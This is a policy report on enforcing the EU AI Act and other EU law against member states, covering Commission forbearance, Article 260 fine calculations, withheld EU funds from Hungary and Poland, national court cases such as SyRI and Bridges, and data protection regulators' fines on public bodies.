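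The judgment undermined the grounds for banning the marches. It did not decide whether the police could use facial recognition on the marchers, because the case began in 2022 and the rules on facial recognition dated from 2025. It may still help in later AI cases, since the Commission can now argue that surveillance aimed at a minority breaches the EU's values even where the AI Act is unclear. It is uncertain how far the Court would extend Article 2 to a state that breaks fewer other rules.

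Viktor Orbán, whose government had passed these laws, lost the election that same April, and Péter Magyar took office as prime minister in May. The police approved the 2026 Budapest march on 29 May (Watermark Out News, 2026), and tens of thousands joined it on 27 June. In September Magyar announced that he would amend the child protection law, which could also help release EU money withheld from Hungary. Parliament passed the amendment on 13 October by 139 votes to 51. According to *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), the law no longer bans portraying or promoting sexual and gender diversity to minors, and instead covers material that could seriously impair a child's development. *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (Bayer, 2026) reported that human rights advocates welcomed the vote but still saw decisive gaps.

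Changing the child protection law does not repeal the police's facial recognition powers, which are in the acts on assemblies, infractions and facial recognition that parliament amended in 2025. Unless parliament changes those acts too, police can still use the technology on someone who jaywalks. Now that Pride is legal again, few people have a reason to campaign against this.

It is hard to say whether this was forbearance. The Commission may have lacked evidence of live scanning, or expected its pending case to settle the matter. Or it may have preferred to wait for an election due within a year, which would fit Cheruvu's finding that it times its cases around changes of government. Orbán was a frequent opponent, but he could also veto EU decisions that need unanimity, including most foreign policy. The AI Act did not help the marchers of 2025, and Hungary's voters changed the policy before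 an AI case could.

### Remedies for a reluctant enforcer

A fixed deadline for opening a case would give the Commission less discretion. The history of EU Pilot suggests that this can work, because cases that followed automatically from a missed notification avoided political screening. A rule could require a letter of formal notice within, say, three months of any missed deadline for naming an authority. In April 2026 the Commission set itself a six-month target for directives, which it could also extend to regulations such as the AI Act without new legislation.

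Deadlines suit breaches that anyone can verify. In a dispute like the Hungarian one, officials who ran out of time might close the file or send a weak letter that the government could easily answer. The Commission would also have to staff the extra cases on top of its backlog. It could easily withdraw a promise it had made only to itself, and governments would soon point that out. A binding duty to sue would probably require a treaty change, since Article 258 provides only that the Commission "may" go to Court.

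Publishing the reasons for dropping a case would be much easier. The Commission can easily hide its forbearance by granting it in private talks with each government. A lawyer for an environmental group told Kelemen and Pavone that campaigners could put far more pressure on governments if they knew about investigations. The European Ombudsman criticised EU Pilot's lack of transparency. Members of the European Parliament could use published reasons too. Waters found more cases in years when members sent the Commission more written questions, although this result depended on how the model was set up.

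The Commission can argue that confidentiality helps governments back down without losing face, and the Dutch dislike of bad headlines gives this some support. The argument is stronger while talks continue than after they end. The greater danger is that the Commission's reasons for closing a case would be empty. In 2017 it announced that it would close cases when this was "appropriate from a policy point of view", which could justify any decision. Useful reasons would state whether the government had complied, whether the evidence was too weak, or whether the Commission had other priorities. For police systems, it could give these reasons without revealing operational details.

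A separate prosecutor would address the motive for holding back. An office that never proposes laws does not need the Council's votes, and it would not have to drop cases when the euro or a pandemic occupies the commissioners. Enforcement was most active when civil servants and lawyers ran it with little supervision, but it was also cruder, and some colleagues called the keenest enforcers "ayatollahs".

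Creating such an office would almost certainly need a treaty change, which every government it might prosecute would have to ratify. Those governments would also influence its budget and appointments. An independent prosecutor could still face Falkner's problem of winning judgments that determined governments ignore. It also could not offer a lenient timetable in return for a firm promise elsewhere, which sometimes gets results sooner. A more modest reform would restore the old rule that nobody can close a file without the consent of the Commission's Legal Service. The same conflict of interest would arise in any international AI body that both wrote and enforced the rules, so its founders would be wise to separate the two jobs at the start, before any government has a case to fear.

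Article 259 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union already lets one member state sue another. The government bringing the case must first take its complaint to the Commission, but if the Commission gives no opinion within three months, the government can go to the Court of Justice without one. Yet Deters and Bornemann found only six such cases between 1954 and 2022, compared with the 2,395 enforcement cases in their main sample.

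Governments have good reasons to avoid suing one another. A state that sues a neighbour invites a lawsuit in return, and in June 2026 two-thirds of them could have been sued over their own AI authorities. Suing also damages relations with the other state, while the benefit is shared by all the rest. It works best when one country's breach harms another, for example if a state certified unsafe AI products that companies then sold across the EU. Police who scan a crowd mostly harm people in their own country, so other governments have little reason to sue.

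## Fines and withheld money

A government that loses a first case at the Court of Justice usually owes nothing. In a note to a complainant, the European Commission (2022) explained that the Court cannot annul a national law that conflicts with EU law or order the state to compensate the people it harmed. If the government ignores the judgment, the Court can fine it under Article 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, or the EU can hold back money it would otherwise pay the country from its budget.

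### How the Court sets a fine

When the Commission takes a state back to the Court for ignoring a judgment, it must propose a penalty payment, a lump sum or both, according to the European Commission's *Financial sanctions* page. It calculates them as follows:

daily penalty payment = flat rate × seriousness × duration × ability to pay

lump sum = flat rate × seriousness × ability to pay × days of breach

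The flat rates have been €3,560 a day for the penalty payment and €1,190 a day for the lump sum since March 2026, when the European Commission published its *Annual update of data used for calculation of financial sanctions* (2026). Seriousness is scored from 1 to 20, based on the importance of the rule and the effects of the breach. Duration is scored from 1 to 3 and grows by 0.10 a month, so a breach of 13 months scores 1.3. In a second case, both the duration score and the days counted for the lump sum start from the first judgment, as Leirimaa explained to the Finnish parliament in *Komission tiedonanto* (2023).

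Ability to pay is the state's GDP divided by the average GDP of all member states. This gives 6.49 for Germany and 0.03 for Malta. Each state also has a minimum lump sum, from €100,000 for Malta to €21.57 million for Germany, and the Commission proposes the minimum if the formula gives a smaller amount.

The Court has twice made the Commission change how it measures ability to pay. The Commission used to combine GDP with a state's votes in the Council, and later with its seats in the European Parliament. From 2023 it gave population a weight of one third. In a 2024 case involving Poland, the Court objected that a large population does not necessarily make a state better able to pay. The European Commission's *Modification of the calculation method for financial sanctions* (2025) therefore left GDP as the only measure. Ireland's factor has risen from 0.55 to 0.84, mostly because of this change.

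Seriousness leaves the most room for argument. The Commission used to give a score of 10 to every state that had not transposed a directive at all. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this automatic score in *Commission v Estonia* (2025), which concerned a directive protecting whistleblowers. Estonia already had scattered laws that gave whistleblowers some protection, so its delay did less harm than having no rules at all would have.

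The Commission had proposed a lump sum of €600 for each day since the directive's deadline, or about €700,000 by the date of the judgment, and a penalty payment of €2,340 a day. The Court ordered Estonia to pay a lump sum of €500,000 and a penalty of €1,500 a day, according to Delano's *Luxembourg condemned for late transposition of whistleblowers directive*. Estonia had also pointed to an election that delayed its bill and to its good record, but the Court accepted neither excuse. Denmark, whose bill on AI supervision lapsed with an election, could expect the Court to reject that excuse too.

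### Why the fast track does not reach the AI Act

Article 260(3), which the Lisbon Treaty added, lets the Court fine a state in a first case over an untransposed directive. The Court explained in the Estonian case that the rule is meant to end such breaches sooner and simplify the procedure. The rule suits these breaches because the Commission only has to show that it received no notification.

Article 260(3)'s fast track does not cover regulations, because they apply without transposition. But the European Court of Auditors' *Enforcing EU law* (2024) points out that a regulation may still require national laws to name authorities or set penalties. The AI Act requires both. The Commission already pursues governments that lack such laws under other regulations. In June 2026 it sent France a first warning and Spain a second over missing national rules on penalties for breaches of the EU's instant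 payments regulation, as MLex's *France, Spain under EU scrutiny over instant payments implementation rules* (2026) reported. Like governments that transpose a directive late, these governments have failed to pass a required law, but the fast track does not apply to them.

The auditors added up the Commission's target times for its own decisions, leaving out the time the Court takes. By those targets, a case over a missing transposition law should take at most 18 months, and other cases up to six and a half years. After a first judgment, the Commission aims to return to the Court or close the case within 18 months. In 2023 this took 42.8 months on average, partly because the Commission was clearing out old files, but the average was already 28.1 months in 2022.

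Lawmakers could put governments' duties to set up supervision in a short directive alongside the regulation. A state that missed the directive's deadline would then risk a fine in the first court case over it. This would help when laws or authorities are missing, but not when a police force uses banned cameras, because Article 260(3) does not cover what a state does after it has notified the Commission of its laws.

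### What two years of defiance would cost

Suppose the Court rules that Germany and Estonia have failed to name their AI authorities, and both ignore the judgment. The Commission brings a second case, which the Court decides exactly two years after its first judgment. Germany passed its law in July 2026 and is included only because it has the EU's largest economy. Estonia had named neither kind of authority by June 2026.

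Nobody has yet scored the seriousness of a missing AI authority. The calculation uses 10, the Commission's old score for a state that had transposed nothing. Two years of breach give a duration score of 2.4. Germany's lump sum is then

€1,190 × 10 × 6.49 × 730 days ≈ €56.4 million,

and its penalty payment after the second judgment is

€3,560 × 10 × 2.4 × 6.49 ≈ €554,500 a day.

| | Germany | Estonia |
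|---|---|---|
| Lump sum for each day of breach | €77,231 | €714 |
| Lump sum for two years | €56.4 million | €521,000 |
| Lump sum as a share of GDP | 0.0013% | 0.0013% |
| Penalty payment per day after the second judgment | €554,500 | €5,130 |
| Penalty payments for one further year | €202 million | €1.9 million |
| Further year's payments as a share of GDP | 0.0047% | 0.0047% |

The lump sum is the same share of GDP for both countries because the ability-to-pay factor is proportional to GDP. Each country pays only €13 for every €1 million its economy produces in a year.

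The AI Act caps fines for companies at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Germany's lump sum is larger than €35 million, but a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €700 million, about twelve times Germany's lump sum. Estonia's lump sum is less than a sixtieth of €35 million. The percentages for states and companies are not strictly comparable, because GDP is not a government's income. But Germany's public revenue is nearly half of its GDP, and its lump sum would still be less than 0.003% of that revenue.

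The Commission's 2025 communication on fines states that a penalty payment must be higher than the benefit the state gains from the breach, but the formula does not measure that benefit. For an AI authority, the benefit is mainly the money saved on staff. If an AI engineer costs €70,000 a year, Estonia's lump sum for two years equals the cost of fewer than four engineers. Estonia would save more than that by not hiring a team of ten, even if it were certain to be fined. If it saw a one in twenty chance of having to pay the lump sum, its expected cost would be about €26,000. The penalty payment of €1.9 million a year would exceed the savings, since it would pay for about 27 engineers. But it starts only after the second judgment, and a government that doubts the case will get that far will give it little weight.

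The benefit a police force gets from a surveillance system is harder to express in money. The formula can account for such a case only through the seriousness score, which can at most double the amounts in the table.

The calculated sums show what the Commission would probably ask for. In a second case, the Court could impose far more, because the limit on what it may impose applies only to the fast track.

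### Have fines worked?

By the end of 2023, the Court had fined states in 47 cases. In 31 of them, the state changed its law and the Commission closed the case, on average 1.3 years after the fine. The other 16 cases were still open. Their fines had reached about €1.4 billion, compared with €259 million in the closed cases. Italy alone accounted for about €1 billion.

The average of 1.3 years is too optimistic because it leaves out the states that had not complied. In 13 of the 16 open cases the state had been paying for more than three years, and in six of those for more than eight. Counting the open cases at these minimum times gives

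(31 × 1.3 + 7 × 3 + 6 × 8) ÷ 47 ≈ 2.3 years,

which is the shortest the true average could be. It grows for as long as the open cases last.

All but one of the open cases concerned the environment or competition. The Commission told the auditors that these judgments often cover many breaches, some of which can be fixed only by building new infrastructure. A state cannot build sewage works as quickly as it can pass a law. Naming an AI authority takes only a law and a budget, so it resembles the cases that closed, but giving the authority enough engineers might take years. For breaches that a state can repair only in stages, the Commission can propose a fine that shrinks as the state makes progress, according to Leirimaa. It could propose such a fine for a state whose AI authority is hiring gradually.

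The auditors cite four academic studies, by Gerda Falkner, Andreas Hofmann, Burelli and Wennerås, to support their conclusion that fines do not always end a breach. Hofmann is more hopeful about pressure in general. In his 2018 study, he argues that the interest groups that benefit from a breach lose influence over the government as the case escalates.

These figures all describe the hardest disputes. Between 2012 and 2023, states settled 96.6% of cases before the Commission proposed any fine. The Commission believes that the threat of a fine speeds up compliance. If so, much of the effect occurs in cases outside the 47. The Commission asked for fines in 45 of its 82 referrals to the Court in 2023, according to DevelopmentAid's *Commission enforcement of EU law in 2023 brings benefits*, and in 20 of 71 in 2025, according to Eunews (2026).

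The Commission's lawsuit against Ireland probably hurried a process that was nearly complete. The Commission sued on 30 January 2024 because Ireland had not fully transposed into national law a directive on parents' and carers' working conditions. Ireland had already passed a law for this in 2023 and was drawing up the last missing piece, a code of practice. It completed the transposition on 6 March, five weeks after the lawsuit, and the Commission dropped its request for a penalty payment of €14,850 a day. The Commission still asked for a lump sum of €1,917,300 for the 581 days of delay, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Ireland* (2025) records.

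Similarly, in April 2024 the Court ordered Poland to pay €7 million and €40,000 a day for failing to implement the EU's whistleblowing directive, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *ECJ fines Poland for failing to implement EU Directive on Whistleblowing*. Parliament passed the law that June, but a bill was already before it when the Court ruled, and a government friendlier to the EU had taken office the previous December. In both countries, the fined government did not object to the rule, and most states without an AI authority would be in the same position.

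### Unpaid fines

The EU's Court of Justice fined Poland twice in 2021 for disobeying its orders. Czechia sued Poland that year over Turów, an open-pit coal mine near their border, in one of the few cases that one member state has brought against another. In May the Court ordered Poland to stop mining while the case was pending. Poland carried on, and in September the Court fined it €500,000 a day. In October the Court fined Poland another €1 million a day in a separate case, because it had not suspended a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges.

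Poland refused to pay, so the Commission subtracted the money from EU funds the country was supposed to receive. It took €68.5 million for the mine and several hundred million euros for the disciplinary chamber. Poland challenged the deductions for the mine, and the EU's General Court upheld them in 2024.

The mine never stopped operating, and Poland instead settled with Czechia in February 2022. The larger fine had more effect. Poland replaced the disciplinary chamber in 2022, and the Court halved the fine in April 2023 because it thought the change partly complied with its order.

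The Court imposed these fines to enforce interim measures, not under Article 260. Interim measures matter for AI because they are the only quick way to fine a state for breaking a regulation. In both Polish cases, the fine came about four months after the order. If the Commission had sued Hungary over face recognition at Pride marches and obtained such an order, a daily fine could have followed within months. The Commission would first have had to send its two warnings and convince the Court that waiting for a judgment would cause serious harm. Such harm would be easier to argue for people under surveillance than for a state's failure to set up an office.

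Hungary's largest fine came under Article 260. In December 2020 the Court ruled that the country was unlawfully denying people access to asylum. Hungary largely ignored the judgment, and in June 2024 the Court ordered it to pay €200 million and a further €1 million a day. That daily fine is about 15 times the €66,000 or so that the formula would give for Hungary at today's rates, with the highest scores for seriousness and duration. Hungary did not pay, and the Commission deducted the money from EU funds. A year later Hungary was still in breach and the daily fine was still running.

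Deducting a fine from a government's EU payments solves the problem of collecting the money, but it does not make the government comply. It may even weaken the pressure to comply, because the government can tell voters that it refused to pay, while the loss shows up as smaller EU payments.

A state could increase the pressure by charging the fine to whichever part of government caused it. Finland has such a rule for Åland, a self-governing group of islands. If the Court fines Finland for something Åland did or failed to do, Åland owes the Finnish state that amount. A national law could take a fine for unlawful face recognition out of the police budget, so that the people who decide whether to switch the cameras off would also bear the cost. But the police might make up the money by cutting services to the public.

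### The 2020 conditionality regulation

The amounts are far greater when the EU withholds its own spending. A 2020 regulation, in force since January 2021, allows the EU to suspend or reduce payments to a state that breaches the rule of law. The breach must harm the EU budget, or seriously risk doing so, in a sufficiently direct way. The Commission proposes the measures and the Council adopts them by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Hungary and Poland challenged the regulation, and the Court of Justice upheld it in February 2022.

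The EU has used its rule-of-law conditionality mechanism against only one country, according to Belga News Agency's *European Court of Auditors sees shortcomings in protection of EU financial interests*. In December 2022 the Council froze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's cohesion funds, which pay for development in poorer regions, because of corruption and weak controls on public contracts. That was about 3% of Hungary's annual GDP. It was also more than 2,000 times the roughly €2.7 million that Hungary would owe under the Article 260 formula for ignoring a judgment for two years.

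It also harmed students and researchers, which a fine does not do. The Council barred new EU grants to Hungarian universities run by trusts, many of which had politicians close to the government on their boards. Students at these universities lost access to the Erasmus+ exchange programme, and researchers lost access to Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund.

On 13 October 2026 the Council released €4.2 billion and lifted the restrictions on universities. According to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026), Hungary's government had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation in the preceding months. It had strengthened safeguards against corruption, tightened rules on conflicts of interest and given more power to the Integrity Authority, which monitors how Hungary spends EU money. The exchange and research programmes could resume in spring 2027, more than four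 years after the freeze.

The remaining €2.1 billion is probably permanently lost. EU budget commitments lapse if a country does not use them in time, and Hungary lost about €1 billion this way at the end of 2024. A freeze that lasts long enough therefore becomes a permanent loss, which is a harsher punishment than the designers' term "suspension" suggests.

### The money or the election?

The timing suggests that the election explains Hungary's reforms. Orbán's government did not satisfy the Council between December 2022 and April 2026, even though part of the frozen money lapsed in that time. Magyar took office in May, and on 9 September Euronews' *Hungary takes one more step to normalise relations with Brussels* (2026) reported that Hungary had formally notified the Commission that it had met the conditions. When the Council approved the release, the Commission credited reforms made since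 May, according to Lrytas' *ES šalys pritarė 4,2 mlrd. eurų finansavimo Vengrijai atblokavimui* (2026).

Orbán had reasons to hold out that were unrelated to the size of the sum. Stronger anti-corruption bodies could have investigated his allies, while the whole country bore the cost of the freeze. Punishing states generally raises this problem, which is worst when the rule threatens the people in power.

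But withholding money did lead to some reforms before the election. Hungary set up the Integrity Authority in 2022 to try to avoid the freeze, though the new government evidently thought the authority needed more power. In 2023 Hungary changed its laws on the courts, and that December the Commission released about €10.2 billion that it had been withholding under separate rules. The Commission released the money a day before a summit at which the EU needed Orbán's cooperation on Ukraine, and the European Parliament sued it over the decision. So a government may make limited reforms to get money released, and an enforcer may have its own reasons for accepting them.

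The money may also have affected the election. Magyar campaigned on a promise to bring the EU funds home, and voters may have blamed Orbán for losing them. Nobody can separate this effect from that of other issues, such as the economy and corruption itself. The frozen money probably also influenced the new government's priorities. A government elected to fight corruption would have changed some of these laws anyway, but the money gave it a reason to do so within months and to follow the EU's list.

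Poland's experience supports the same conclusion. The EU withheld tens of billions of euros in pandemic recovery and cohesion money over the independence of Polish courts. In December 2023 Donald Tusk's government replaced the one responsible, and in February 2024 the Commission cleared the way to pay, largely on the basis of a reform plan. Two countries are too few to be sure, but these cases suggest that withheld money can bring minor concessions from a hostile government and faster reform from a willing one, though it rarely makes a hostile government willing to reform.

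The Commission may also judge a friendly government more leniently, and it tends to time its cases around changes of government. In July 2026, Euronews' *EU far right cries foul, but Commission unfazed by Magyar's 'purgatorium'* (2026) reported that Orbán's allies across Europe were alarmed by a raid on his party's headquarters in a corruption investigation and by how the new government had ended the president's mandate. The Commission seemed broadly on Magyar's side. Orbán's allies have an obvious interest in complaining, but a condition on funds will look partisan unless outsiders can check whether a government has met it.

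### What a condition on AI funding would need

The 2020 regulation is poorly suited to enforcing AI rules. A police force that unlawfully scans a crowd breaks the AI Act, as does a ministry that never names a regulator, but neither directly harms the EU budget. The regulation might apply if officials used an untested system to award EU grants, but for most breaches the EU would need a new legal basis to withhold money.

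The rules on cohesion funds are a closer model. They make payment depend on the country's respect for the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights in the programmes the money supports, and the Commission used them to withhold funds from Hungary, partly over its child protection law. Lawmakers could add a condition to the funds that pay for police and border technology, so that a force could receive EU money for an AI system only after registering the system and completing the rights impact assessment. The EU would then not have to recover money later, and students and farmers would not lose money because of what the police did. American federal agencies attach conditions to grants in much the same way.

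A broader condition could make a larger sum depend on whether a country has working AI authorities. The test should be one that a government cannot meet on paper alone, such as a minimum number of technical staff or a yearly count of inspected public bodies. The sum should also be in proportion to the breach. Most governments without an AI authority are slow rather than hostile, and a modest amount with a deadline might be enough to move the bill creating one up the parliamentary timetable.

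The vote in the Council would be a serious obstacle. In June 2026 only nine states had both kinds of AI authority, and a qualified majority needs 15, so at least six of the late states would have had to vote for a penalty that could apply to them next. The EU's budget rules for euro countries deal with this by reversing the vote, so that a fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it. But this leaves more of the decision with the Commission, which in 2016 recommended cancelling fines on Spain and Portugal for excessive deficits. An automatic condition would be harder to evade, as long as it depended on facts as simple as whether a name is missing from a public list.

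Conditions on EU money also affect countries very unevenly. Poorer members receive much more from the EU than they pay in, so they have a lot to lose. Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark pay in more than they receive, so the threat of losing EU money matters less to them, although their police and welfare offices are just as capable of misusing AI. The conditions have almost no influence on intelligence services, which pay for their systems out of national budgets.

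## National courts, regulators and auditors

The threat of losing EU money means little to a country that pays in more than it gets back. But that country's judges, regulators, auditors and parliament can each act against a police force or a ministry without waiting for the European Commission or a vote in the Council. Political scientists call this decentralised enforcement. It can be more precise than EU enforcement, because a judge can order one welfare office to stop using one system. However, the state also writes the rules of procedure and pays the judges and regulators who enforce the law against it.

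### Relying on EU law before a national judge

In the 1960s the Court of Justice ruled that people can rely on EU law directly in national courts and that it overrides conflicting national law. In *Wir müssen reden*, Eliantonio (2016) explains that the drafters of the treaties meant national cases to complement the Commission's own, because the Commission sees little of how national authorities apply EU law. Hofmann points out in *Legal Rights and Practical Effects* that injunctions and damages are often available only in national courts.

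An EU rule works this way only if it is clear and unconditional. The AI Act's ban on live face recognition probably qualifies. If police in a country that has not authorised the technology arrest someone after a camera match, the defence lawyer can argue that the scan was unlawful, and the judge has to apply the ban even if the government never passed any AI legislation. Whether the judge also excludes the evidence depends mostly on national law. A citizen would find it much harder to invoke the duty to give an AI authority "adequate" resources, because that duty leaves the state a lot of choice and is not owed to anyone in particular.

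A judge who is unsure what EU law means can refer a question to the Court of Justice, and a court of last instance normally has to. The judge suspends the case, usually for more than a year, and then applies the answer. Courts in all 27 member states have to follow it, so a small dispute can change the law across the EU. In a case referred by an Austrian judge, a phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled in February 2025 that data protection law, which also binds welfare offices, entitled her to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data. A firm that claims trade secrecy has to let a regulator or judge weigh the claim.

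The AI Act has had less time to produce such cases. A court in Sofia referred an early one in November 2024, but it concerned a phone company's automated billing, not a public body. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer, including a public office, uses a high-risk system in a decision that significantly affects them. That right will probably matter little before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, so people who challenge government algorithms still rely mainly on privacy and data protection law.

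### More references, fewer prosecutions

National courts now send far more cases to the EU Court of Justice than the Commission does. *What Happened to Centralised Enforcement?* (Hofmann, 2026) shows that the Court gave about 400 judgments on references from national courts in 2019 and about 370 in 2024. Its judgments in infringement cases have fallen to levels last seen in the 1980s, when the EU had fewer than half as many members.

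Hofmann argues that the European Commission encouraged this shift by "outsourcing" enforcement to private parties. As it brought fewer cases itself, it worked to make domestic lawsuits easier. In environmental law, for example, it promoted access to national courts to strengthen civil society's role as a "watchdog". The motive is plausible, since a citizen's lawsuit does not lose the Commission any goodwill in the Council.

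One trend did not necessarily cause the other. Many references come from disputes between private parties, or from judges who need a point of law clarified. Hofmann also finds that the number of new directives explains about 75% of the variation in how many cases each Commission sent to the Court, though the comparison covers only eight terms of office. He concludes that private lawsuits fill only part of the gap. Nobody knows how large a part, because data on national cases that never reach Luxembourg are hard to obtain.

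By his count, the Commission has decided to refer only 219 cases based on regulations since 1978, fewer than five a year for the whole EU. Some of its departments admitted in 2023 that they rely almost entirely on complaints to learn how states apply regulations. The AI Act is a regulation, so much of the work of enforcing it against governments will probably fall to people inside each country. The Act gives them limited help. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, and consumer groups can enforce the Act through collective lawsuits. But those lawsuits can only be brought against traders, so a consumer group could sue a chatbot company this way but not a police force.

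### Damages from the state

In the 1980s an Italian firm owed its employee Andrea Francovich about six million lire in wages. An EU directive required states to guarantee the pay of workers whose employers became insolvent, but Italy had not written it into national law. In 1991 the Court of Justice ruled that a state must compensate people for losses caused by its breach of EU law. Francovich probably never received the money, because the Court later ruled that the directive did not cover his employer's kind of insolvency.

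In later cases the Court set three conditions for a claim: the rule must be meant to give rights to individuals, the breach must be sufficiently serious, and the breach must have directly caused the loss. The first condition would probably defeat most claims over a missing AI authority. In 2004 the Court rejected a claim by German savers who blamed poor supervision for the collapse of their bank, because the EU's banking directives gave depositors no right to have the regulator act. In 2022 it gave a similar answer to a Paris resident who blamed the state for illegal levels of air pollution.

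A person whom the police scanned illegally would have a better argument on the first two conditions but might struggle to show a loss worth suing over. Damages claims suit people with measurable losses, such as a family whose benefits stopped because of a faulty fraud score. If a system did this to thousands of families, the total damages could easily exceed the lump sum in an infringement case, which for Estonia would be about half a million euros for two years of non-compliance.

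### Two judgments on government algorithms

In 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system, breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Public bodies such as a city council, the tax office and the benefits agency could jointly ask the social affairs minister to link their records on work, tax, housing and property. The system then produced "risk reports" on people who seemed worth investigating. Five projects began after a law authorised it in 2014, four of them aimed at particular neighbourhoods in Rotterdam, Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel. According to the court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the ministry kept the reports in a register but told the people in it only if they asked.

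Few people would think to ask whether they were on the list, so a lawsuit from someone on it was unlikely. Instead, a coalition of human rights and privacy groups, two well-known writers and a council representing benefit clients sued in March 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. In February 2020 the court held that the system, SyRI, was too opaque for anyone to verify, and that the law behind it breached the right to private life and so had no binding effect. The government did not appeal. In 2024, however, the Dutch parliament passed a wider law on data sharing between public bodies, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

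A British case from the same year produced a more modest result. South Wales Police had used live face recognition about 50 times and scanned an estimated 500,000 faces, nearly all of people on no watchlist. Edward Bridges, a campaigner who had walked past the cameras in Cardiff, sued with the support of the civil liberties group Liberty. He lost in 2019 and appealed. As the Court of Appeal's *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges)* (2020) records, he then won on three of five grounds:

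- Officers had too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist.
- The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient, because it assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to private life.
- The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The judges rejected his argument that the scanning was disproportionate, because they thought its benefits were potentially great and its effect on him was minor. They granted a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully on the three points. A force could satisfy all three with better documents and some testing, and South Wales Police later rewrote its policies and resumed scanning.

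British police now use live facial recognition far more. London's Metropolitan Police ran a six-month pilot in Croydon with cameras mounted on street furniture. More than 470,000 people walked past and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The pilot scanned nearly as many faces in one borough as South Wales Police had in all its trials. The Met plans to extend the cameras to the West End by the end of 2026. The government has promised a dedicated law, but Liberty's director told Foot (2026), in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, that police were introducing fixed cameras before that law existed. In November, Big Brother Watch (2026) reported that 100 London officers had begun testing handheld face recognition on the streets.

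Both rulings made governments write clearer rules, but neither held that governments may never use such systems. The Dutch ruling stopped a system because the defect was in the statute, which only parliament could replace, whereas the police in Bridges could fix the defects by rewriting their own paperwork.

### How often a win changes practice

The European Court of Human Rights provides the broadest evidence on what happens after a government loses in court. It hears cases against the 46 members of the Council of Europe. A state that loses must pay any compensation the court awards and take "general measures" to stop the breach from happening to others. A committee of the member governments supervises both, and at the end of 2024 it was still supervising about 3,900 judgments. The European Implementation Network, a group that tracks these cases, has repeatedly found that states had yet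 to carry out more than 40% of the leading judgments (those that reveal a new problem) from the previous decade.

This figure makes governments look worse by including judgments only a year or two old, but it also makes them look better because the committee can close a case after reading the government's own account of its reforms. Most states can easily pay what the Court orders, but changing what police officers do every day takes longer, even for a willing government. In 2008 the Court ruled against Britain for keeping the DNA and fingerprints of people who had not been convicted, and Parliament changed the law in 2012.

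In its first judgment on face recognition, in 2023, the Court ruled against Russia. Moscow police had used the technology to find a man who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a protester. By then the Council of Europe had expelled Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, and the ruling had no visible effect on Russian policing. Judges in the Council's 46 remaining member countries can still cite the ruling, which may help claimants there.

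### Regulators that police their own state

A data protection authority can inspect a public body without waiting for a victim to sue. Under the AI Act, these authorities will also supervise much police AI, so their record is the closest available guide to how that supervision will work.

Data protection authorities have fined public bodies over algorithms and surveillance, though the fines are usually modest. The Dutch authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawfully using nationality data on parents who claimed childcare benefits, and €3.7 million in 2022 over a secret blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The Swedish authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using Clearview AI, an American face-search service. In 2024 the Greek authority fined the migration ministry €175,000 over surveillance systems in camps for asylum seekers. Such fines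 tend to come late. For example, the Dutch tax administration had switched off its blacklist two years before it was fined.

Governments have also limited these fines in law. A survey in the *Post-implementation review* (2024) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, found that over a third of European Economic Area countries allow no data protection fines on public bodies and another third reduce them. The review also evaluates an attempt to regulate public bodies mostly without fines.

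From June 2022 to June 2024, the ICO fined public bodies only for the worst breaches and published reprimands for the rest. The commissioner, John Edwards, argued that fining a public body takes money from services for the people the breach harmed. Public bodies received 60 reprimands in those two years, up from 39 in the previous two. The ICO reports imposing £1.2 million in fines and estimates that it would have proposed £23.2 million without this policy.

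| Public body | What happened | Fine considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Education | A third party used a database of learners' records for commercial purposes | £10.03 million | Reprimand |
| Police Service of Northern Ireland | A spreadsheet error exposed the workforce's personal details | £5.6 million | Fine of £750,000 |
| Sussex Police and Surrey Police | An app recorded all calls on officers' work phones | £1 million each | Reprimands |
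| Ministry of Defence | An email exposed the addresses of people eligible for an Afghan relocation scheme | £700,000 | Fine of £350,000 |
| Cabinet Office | It published names and addresses from the New Year Honours list | £500,000 | Fine of £50,000 |

The Northern Irish fine makes up most of the £1.2 million, but the ICO imposed it in October 2024, after the trial had ended. The other three fines add up to £478,400.

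The ICO's own economists evaluated the trial, which had no control group. They surveyed data protection officers, the staff who advise a body on compliance, and the main results come from only 22 of them in central and devolved government. Eight of the 22 thought the ICO's closer engagement had improved compliance, and eight saw no change. About four in five agreed that fines hurt the victims of a breach, though their own employers would have paid the fines.

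Reports of specific changes are better evidence than these opinions. After the ICO reprimanded the Department for Work and Pensions for failing to black out personal information, seven of the ten departments that answered a follow-up survey had changed their own procedures. The Ministry of Defence said that a reprimand for replying slowly to people who asked for their data had helped it get the resources to fix the problem. But one body said it had already addressed nearly everything in its reprimand before receiving it.

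Fines fell for the whole public sector, but only central government received extra attention from the regulator. Most officials there said senior managers took data protection at least as seriously as before. Several officers elsewhere, including in local councils, said they now found it harder to argue for money and staff. One kept quiet about the new policy so colleagues would go on fearing a fine. This suggests that any improvement came from the regulator's attention, not from the lower fines. A local council with a badly tested welfare algorithm would be likely to get the lower fines without the extra attention.

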